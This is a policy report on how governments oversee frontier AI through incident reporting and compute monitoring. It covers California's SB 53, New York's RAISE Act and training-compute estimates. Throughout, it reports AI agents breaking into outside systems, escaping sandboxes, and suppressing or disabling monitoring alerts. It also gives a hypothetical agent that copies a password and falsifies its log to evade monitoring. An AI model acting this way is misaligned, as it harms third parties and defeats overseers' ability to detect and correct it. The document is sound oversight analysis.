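# Government incident reporting and compute planning in the oversight of frontier AI

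## How a government learns what an AI developer is doing

Governments use incident reporting and compute monitoring to follow the work of the companies that build the most capable AI models. An authority learns from incident reports that something has gone wrong. It learns from records of compute (computing power) who has the machines to train a large model, and sometimes that a training run is about to begin. Laws and proposals in the United States, the European Union, China and South Korea use one method or both. Many apply only to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more compute than a legal threshold.

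Incident reporting and compute planning both exist because governments know less than developers about the models being built. A developer trains and tests a model for months before release, and its staff often use the model during that time. The company keeps the logs on its servers. If the model misbehaves in a test, the staff are the first who could notice, and outsiders often see nothing.

Even when a failure affects someone outside the company, the company can be slow to disclose it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents (an AI system that acts on its own through software tools) had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's model Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google disclosed this publicly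 only after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked.

Developers sometimes don't know about incidents involving their own AI systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, other developers quickly found similar incidents. According to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, nobody had discovered or disclosed these before. A company may know about an incident and keep quiet, or the evidence may be in a log that nobody has read. A duty to report covers only incidents the company knows about, so it does little about unread logs unless the company must also check them.

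### Hazard, near miss and incident

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not.

Suppose a developer tests a coding agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and an engineer mistypes one line of the network filter, which leaves a way out to the internet. This opening is a hazard, even though no agent has found it yet. It leads to a near miss if an agent finds it and writes a script to go through it, but the run hits its time limit before the script starts. It leads to an incident if another agent does run its script, enters a clinic's booking server and deletes a week of appointments, and a patient misses dialysis.

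If Wednesday's agent had instead entered the clinic's server, looked around and changed nothing, published definitions would differ on whether this was an incident. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "incident" for actual harm and classify near misses as "hazards". In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use "incident" for both near misses and harm events. They define a hazard as a condition of the system, which becomes a "situation" when the system meets an outside environment and only then can turn into an incident.

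A third approach defines incidents without reference to harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The term excludes actions that an attacker induced. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the guidance defines a control near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

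On a plain reading, the example sorts like this:

| Event | Perset and Aranda | Wei and Heim | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent writes the script; the run ends first | Hazard | Incident (near miss) | Control near miss |
| Agent enters the server and changes nothing | Hazard | Incident (near miss) | Control incident |
| Agent deletes appointments; a patient suffers | Incident | Incident (harm event) | Control incident |

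The choice of words changes what an authority hears about. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran advanced agents on a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. Investigators found no resulting harm, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts. Under a harm-based definition that is zero incidents. Under the US guidance it could be as many as ten, depending on what counts as "significant". (It isn't a failure rate for ordinary products, since the testers allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.)

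Near misses also matter because they are far more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. Nobody has shown that AI failures follow hospital ratios, but if they do even roughly, an authority that counts only harm has few cases to learn from and gets them late. Aviation and nuclear power routinely collect reports of near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The paper also notes that the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws define narrower categories, such as "serious incident", and leave the general term "incident" undefined.

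### Three flows of information

Information about a developer's models can reach a government by self-disclosure, by a report to an authority, or from third parties.

In self-disclosure, a developer publishes its safety policies, test results or incidents in a form it largely chooses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) values public access to this information because journalists, academics and ordinary users are often the first to identify harm from a technology. But the report also cites evidence that developers published little. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclose, the average was 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the effects of models in use. Those scores are two years old, but the report's other objection is less dated. A developer can publish only what it knows,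 and developers alone do not fully understand the risks of what they build.

A company reports to a public authority through a state-facing channel, a route set by law or agreement, whether or not the report is made public. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body, distinguishes such reports from information sharing. Developers, researchers and governments share information continuously and in all directions so that everyone can learn. An incident report is a formal notice made within a fixed period after a particular event, and it normally goes one way, from company to authority. Sharing information about weaknesses with competitors therefore does not by itself inform the government.

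Third parties include victims, government testers, outside researchers, whistleblowers and cloud providers. A victim sees the damage but may not know that an AI agent caused it. A cloud provider sees how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single actor sees every sign of harm, and automated monitoring inside a company doesn't solve this. In one study they cite of generative-AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

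Information held by third parties does not automatically reach the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. Developers' terms of service often prohibit outside researchers from doing safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of law, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that an employee who sees the company release a model against its own safety policy may have no such breach to report.

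According to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned about breaches by AI agents in 2026 from independent research, AI firms, the companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators. Regulators were not among the sources, although several jurisdictions already had reporting duties by then.

### The California Report's case for adverse-event reporting

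The most developed official argument for reporting to the government came a year before those breaches. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a bill on frontier models that year, asked three scholars for advice on how California should govern the technology. Bommasani and colleagues delivered the final report in June 2025. It recommends adverse-event reporting, a term from medicine for a system that collects accounts of harm and malfunction after a product is in use. The report takes no position on any bill.

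The argument for incident reporting is that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious failure, and regulators cannot list in advance every way a general-purpose model might fail. They can, however, name the outcomes that matter, such as injury, property damage or financial loss, and require a report when one occurs, which brings unexpected causes to light. As reports accumulate, a regulator can spot weaknesses that several companies share, and a company that sees a pattern may fix the problem before it causes an expensive accident. Common forms and procedures should also make it easier for agencies and companies to work on the same problem. Reporting is cheap compared with other regulation, because companies pay for a report only when an incident occurs.

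The claim of low cost needs some care. Bommasani and colleagues themselves cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for the US cybersecurity agency to run its mandatory reports on cyber incidents, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. A system that waits for submissions is cheap partly because it does not go looking, and that leaves it exposed to silence. Compliance has been low even for some mandatory reports, such as those on reactions to vaccines. (How to give companies a reason to report is a question of its own.)

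One proposed incident reporting system would combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and send them to the agency with the relevant expertise. It would start with a tightly defined set of harms and expand that set after periodic reviews, because useful reports were lost among unimportant ones in systems elsewhere that tried to collect everything.

A narrow list of harms works against the first benefit, because it is poorly suited to catching failures that nobody foresaw. The proposed remedy, regular revision, works only if the reports that do arrive contain clues to what the list is missing. The focus on models already in use is a second weakness, at least in hindsight. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that involved no product or customer. GovAI now recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses, as well as incidents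 during training, evaluation and internal use (a developer's use of a model inside the company).

### Training compute

An authority receives incident reports after the event, but it can learn something beforehand from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as multiplications or additions.

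The usual estimate needs only two numbers. *N* is the count of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. *D* is the count of training tokens, the fragments of text from which it learns. Then:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The six comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, the model produces a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust the model. This adds about 4 operations per parameter because it requires two sets of calculations, one for the parameters and one for the signals between layers, and each takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

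Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is twelve times the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It is also slightly above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded.

The formula fits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many large models are sparse, meaning that only some parameters are active for any one token, and *N* should then count only those. If a tenth of the trillion parameters are active, the same training run needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still over the European threshold but well under the American one. Using the total parameter count can therefore overstate the compute by a factor of ten. The estimate also leaves out abandoned runs and the compute used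 to generate synthetic training data, and a law has to specify whether those count.

A computing cluster is a network of AI chips that can train one model together, and its speed is measured in operations per second. If a cluster has 100,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) would then take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

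The scale of frontier training runs makes compute attractive to regulators. A run ties up an enormous, costly installation for weeks. Few companies can pay for one, and the chips and data centers come from a small group of suppliers, so an authority has few places to look. The developer must also reserve the machines months ahead, so it has an estimate of training compute before it has a model. Bommasani and colleagues compare compute with other measures. Test results exist only after training, and user numbers only after release, too late for any duty that should apply during development. Outsiders may be unable to observe the size of the training data. Methods for measuring compute are fairly settled, and the facility's operator may be able to check the developer's figure. That check is weaker when the developer owns the data center, because it is then checking its own figure.

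Compute is still not a good measure of danger, and Bommasani and colleagues would use it at most as an easy-to-apply first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely.

### Three kinds of compute planning

In compute planning, a public authority forecasts, records, allocates or supplies computing power for AI. The term covers three activities with quite different results.

Under an advance notice system, a developer tells an authority that it plans to start, or has started, a training run above some compute threshold. The authority can then ask about safety tests or security while the model is still in training. But it relies on the developer's own estimate of the run's compute, and on the developer choosing to send the notice.

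Records of who owns or rents large clusters also help a government learn what a developer is doing. An authority can require owners to register their clusters, or impose a know-your-customer rule, which requires cloud providers to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute. Egan and Heim proposed such a rule for the United States in a paper that GovAI published in October 2023. Records and notices are most useful together. If a provider's records show that one customer held the 100,000-chip cluster for five weeks, and no notice arrived, an official has a reason to ask what ran on it. The records alone can't answer that, because the customer may have been serving an existing model to users rather than training a new one.

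Public supply of compute means that the state buys or funds machines and gives researchers or small companies time on them. California put its plan for a public cluster, CalCompute, in the same statute as its incident reporting, but supplying compute is not a form of monitoring. A state can find out what users run on its own cluster, but it learns nothing from this about a training run in a private company's data center.

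## California's incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services

Three months after the California Report appeared, Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since January 1, 2026, the act has required frontier developers to report certain failures of their models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters. Large developers must also publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, but incident reports stay confidential.

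According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have sent the reports to the Attorney General and set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths. The final act sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### Who must report

AGORA, a public database of AI laws, includes the full statute in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The statute defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the first training run, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later. The dense model in the earlier example would qualify, but its sparse version would not.

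A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use, and only large ones face fines.

The duty to report falls on the company that developed the model. If an AI agent breaks into a clinic's server, SB 53 doesn't require the clinic to report it, although any member of the public may file a report. The act encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

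### Four kinds of critical safety incident

| Kind of incident | What happens | Must there be harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight theft or tampering | Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or copies them out | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes | Yes: harm that results from that risk |
| Loss of control | The model escapes control | Yes: death or bodily injury |
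| Deception | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | No, but the behavior must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

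"Catastrophic harm" most naturally means that the damage must itself reach that scale, though the text doesn't quite settle the point. On that reading, a developer would have nothing to report if its agent caused $900 million in damage without hurting or deceiving anyone.

Whether a developer must report an incident can depend on luck, as in the earlier example of the dialysis clinic, where an agent deletes a week of appointments. If a patient misses treatment and falls ill, the developer must report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. If the clinic notices the deletion and rebooks everyone in time, the developer doesn't have to report it, even though the agent did the same thing.

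Even if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, this would not be a critical safety incident unless someone died or was injured as a result. The act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, which includes weight theft that leads to loss of property and covers models below the compute threshold. That definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not expand what companies must report.

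Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report when nobody has been harmed. For example, a coding agent on an ordinary task might copy a password it has no permission to access, then edit its activity log so that the monitoring software doesn't detect the copying. This is deception to evade monitoring, and no tester set out to provoke it, but the developer must still decide whether it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. One engineer might argue that a model that conceals its actions could one day hide something far worse, while another might reasonably answer that a falsified log doesn't make 50 deaths any more likely. The statute contains no test for resolving this disagreement, and the developer makes the first decision alone.

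Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in early October 2026 OpenAI said agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI thought this serious enough to file one.

The law's exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. A test of hacking skill isn't obviously one of those, so an agent that deceived its developer during such a test could still fall under the law if the behavior also showed enough added risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly than this, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents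 broke out.

There is a case for a narrow definition, but this one excludes too much. The California Report had advised the state to begin with a tightly defined set of harms, so that trivial reports would not bury useful ones. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But in August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing that even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold".

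### From discovery to the annual summary

Suppose the clinic's patient becomes seriously ill, and on March 2 the developer's staff trace the missed treatment to their agent. The developer then has until March 17 to report to Cal OES, because the codified section, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, starts the 15 days at discovery. Even if the agent had broken in during January, the weeks before March 2 would not count. A later analysis by the California Assembly describes the period as 15 days from the incident, which would be much stricter. The act does not specify how sure the staff must be before they have "discovered" an incident.

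If a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours after discovering the danger. Within that time, it must tell an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority doesn't have to be Cal OES. If the agent is still deleting appointments at other clinics, a call to the local police might satisfy the duty, and the act doesn't specify whether the developer must also report separately to Cal OES.

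The 24-hour duty applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, which, except in cases of deception, means that harm has already occurred. The most urgent case of all may be an agent that is loose in a hospital's network but has not yet hurt anyone. SB 53 doesn't clearly require the developer to warn anybody in that case, though other laws might.

The report itself can be short. It must contain:

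- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The developer does not have to hand over logs, explain the cause or describe a repair. If it learns more after filing, it may amend the report but is not required to.

Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. The act gives the office no power to demand documents or inspect a developer's systems, so if a report lacks detail, officials can ask for more information but cannot require it under this act.

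Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. The list of recipients doesn't include other states, foreign governments or the victim of the incident, so the clinic might never see the report about its own server.

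Journalists and other members of the public can't get the report through a records request either, because the act exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. The legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired security flaw, but it is weaker once the flaw is fixed, and the exemption has no end date. CalMatters (2025) listed the lack of full public visibility among the law's shortcomings in its account of critics' views.

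The public is due to get an annual summary. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous summary, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers. If Cal OES received only one report in a year and newspapers had covered the incident, any useful description would identify the company. A summary that protected the company might contain little more than the number of incidents.

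### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, whether or not an incident has occurred. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and tells Cal OES in writing. The act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable.

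This may be the more valuable channel, because the state can learn about a model before its release and before anything has gone wrong. If a developer's staff have assessed whether a new model could get around the company's oversight, the developer must send an official a summary of their findings on a regular schedule.

How much the official learns depends on the developer, because the act requires a summary of "any assessment" but prescribes no method or minimum level of detail. However, a large developer's published framework must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and the developer must follow that framework. It also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A developer can therefore comply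 by writing an undemanding framework, following it and summarizing the results honestly.

Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries about internal use. The public-records exemption also covers these summaries. Unlike critical safety incidents, they don't have to appear in the annual report to the legislature, so the public may never learn how many Cal OES has received.

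Employees can provide some check on the developer's account. SB 53 protects staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. This partly fills the gap in whistleblower law that the California Report identified, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now also breaks the law. Other employees, such as an engineer who notices a doctored log, must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which gives them weaker protection.

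### How Cal OES has run the system

Cal OES takes reports through a secure online portal that it runs under its cybersecurity center. The Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially, and directs the internal-use summaries to the same portal. The page doesn't state how many reports Cal OES has received or how many people read them.

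California's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first annual summary as due on January 1, 2027, and shows none as filed. The summary is not late, but the system has run for most of its first year without any public measure of its use.

Lawmakers have also had trouble finding out. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. It is also unclear whether the portal has received any reports. If it has received none, that could mean that no incident has met the definition, which is plausible given how narrow it is, or that a developer has decided too readily that its own incident did not count.

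### Fines, and a federal substitute

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if it fails to send a required summary, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is just under 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Frontier developers below the threshold have the same duty to report incidents, but the act provides no fine for failing to do so. This could include a start-up that raised enough money to train a very large model before earning much revenue.

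The biggest enforcement action so far relies on laws other than SB 53. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as well as court orders and the surrender of profits. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

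The complaint, as Xinhua summarizes it, alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. Bonta's office had served the company with an investigative subpoena on September 30. If the figure is right, the state seems to have learned it by using a legal power to demand answers that SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES.

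The act also lets developers follow a federal standard instead of California's incident-reporting rules. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and whose purpose includes assessing, detecting or mitigating catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares that it will comply with the designated standard, meeting that standard satisfies California's incident-reporting duty, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. The declaration can therefore make federal guidance binding on the developer even if the guidance is voluntary under federal law. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

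This would spare companies from filing the same report twice, but the federal standard does not have to require them to report to California at all. Cal OES could designate a good federal system and then depend on federal officials to share the reports they receive.

Under a separate clause, SB 53 ceases to apply to the extent that federal law overrides it. Nothing requires Congress to create an equivalent reporting duty in its place.

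### The problem of sorting reports

In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the act as a way to gather evidence while the technology is still changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, was the lead writer. One contributor has since joined Cal OES, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which the act regulates.

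For incident reporting, their analysis identifies triage (sorting information by urgency) as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. These aims are in tension because collecting more information leaves more to sort.

SB 53 requires little information that would help Cal OES decide which reports are most urgent. Developers' reports and complaints from the public can arrive through the same portal. Officials must review a developer's report, but it doesn't have to say whether the agent is still active, how many outside systems it reached or whether other companies use the same vulnerable software. An official would need those facts to decide whom to call that afternoon. Cal OES could ask for them on its form, since the statute sets out what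 the reporting mechanism must include and doesn't forbid more. But a developer that left the extra fields blank could fairly argue that it had still met its duty.

The narrow definition currently keeps the problem small. Judging roughly from the figure in the suit against OpenAI, one company might have had to file more than 80 reports if California required one for every loss of control, with or without injury. An office could read that many, but it would need staff who can distinguish a harmless test failure from the start of an attack on a third party.

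### Attempts to widen the duty

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for the SB 53 framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. According to KQED, he still defends SB 53 as a strong law but thinks more work is needed.

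Newsom signed two related laws in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither changed what a developer must report to Cal OES. SB 813 provides for certifying independent organizations that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets minimum standards, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) outlined while the bill was pending. These organizations and auditors could eventually find incidents that a developer has missed or played down, but that is some way off. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of May 1, 2027, for the certification criteria and December 1, 2027, for key work on the register.

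On September 18 Newsom went further and ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53 itself. CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that the agencies were to consider how to extend the reportable incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order did not change the reporting duty itself. A spokesperson for Newsom defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated", but its built-in review would not have fixed this problem. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

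The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. It recommends broadening incident reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which SB 53 does not require. Another proposal would let officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, after which Cal OES would have to investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

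Widening the definition of an incident matters more than shortening the deadline, because a 48-hour deadline would do nothing for events that developers need not report at all. Two days after discovering a breach, a company's staff may know little more than that an agent reached a server it should not have. SB 53 makes later amendments optional, so if only the deadline changed, Cal OES could receive a prompt but nearly empty report and nothing afterwards. Requiring a follow-up report on the cause and the repair would give the state both an early warning and a fuller account.

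The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law.

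## New York's 72-hour rule and Illinois's audits

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill with a much wider definition of a reportable incident than California's, but the state replaced that definition before it took effect. The final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, uses California's narrow definition but gives developers 72 hours to report, rather than the 15 days California allows. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that also requires annual independent audits. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

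Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it the following year. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. City & State (2025) called her proposed changes a complete rewrite but reported that legislators strengthened them.

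### Two definitions of an incident

An earlier print of the 2025 bill, published by the New York State Senate, lists four kinds of "safety incident". Each must provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but no one needs to have been hurt. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The version that passed in June also counted known cases of critical harm, according to a client summary by Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025).

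The final law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's term "critical safety incident" and the same four kinds of event. The two definitions compare as follows:

| Event | 2025 bill | 2026 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model acts on its own, other than at a user's request | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if a loss of control causes death or bodily injury |
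| Someone steals the model's weights | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Technical or administrative controls fail critically | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Not a category |
| Someone uses the model without authorization | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Not a category |
| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring | Not a category, but could count as autonomous behavior or a failed control | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke it |

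The rewrite removed most of the early warnings. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, it could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Such a theft is good evidence of increased risk, so the 2025 bill would probably have required the developer to report it within 72 hours. Under the final law, the developer can wait until someone is hurt, which may be too late for officials to do much about the theft. The dropped definition might also have covered some of the agent breaches of 2026.

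The old wording, read literally, covered trivial events. "Behavior other than at the request of a user" included an agent that opens one extra file to finish a job, and "unauthorized use" included an employee who borrows a colleague's password. Only the risk test excluded these, and the bill didn't specify how much evidence was enough or how large the increase in risk had to be. One developer might have reported hundreds of events while another with the same events reported none.

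But the final law has a similar gap, because it copies California's undefined risk standard for deception. The legislature mostly removed kinds of incident from the list, when it could have kept all four and clarified the risk test. Developers did gain one practical advantage, because a company that has classified an event for California can use the same classification in New York.

### Other changes in the rewrite

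The 2025 bill defined a large developer by its spending on compute. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The earlier print also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can be quite capable even though its own training takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. The final law omits this clause, so it covers a distilled model only if that model's own training exceeds the compute threshold. The earlier print would also have let the state see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires. The final law requires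 developers to keep the unredacted protocol for five years, but no clause expressly entitles officials to read it.

In return, New York gained the same quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that California requires. Large developers need New York's agreement to follow a different schedule, whereas in California they need only give written notice.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, claimed in the governor's press release that it moved beyond California's law "in significant ways" (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). It does go further on deadlines and the state's powers, but not on the events that developers must report. Morrison Foerster also points out that the act lacks California's whistleblower protections.

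### What starts the 72-hour clock

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has.

In the earlier example, a coding agent deletes a clinic's appointments and a dialysis patient falls ill. Suppose the developer's staff see the deletions in their logs and read an email from the clinic about the patient at 10 a.m. on March 2. They then have good reason to believe their agent caused an injury, so their report is due in New York by 10 a.m. on March 5. California would give them until March 17.

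Suppose the company instead waits for its investigators, who confirm the cause on March 9. It might argue that it has until March 12, because the statute joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't say that the earlier one controls. Under that reading, the second starting point would serve almost no purpose. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, warns companies not to assume they can always wait for final confirmation. A short regulation could settle which starting point controls.

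The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents closely will face more deadlines than one that monitors them carelessly.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that, according to the state's web page, this notice doesn't replace the 72-hour report. California's SB 53 leaves open whether its own 24-hour notice replaces the regular report. New York's 24-hour duty has the same flaw as California's, since a dangerous agent that hasn't yet hurt anyone may not trigger it.

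The report itself contains the same four items as in California, and later amendments are optional here too.

### An office that can write rules

The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

DIGIT can adopt regulations to carry out the act. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law gives Cal OES no such broad authority. New York's act allows DIGIT to consider requiring information after a critical safety incident, so the office could demand a second report on the cause and the repair without a new law.

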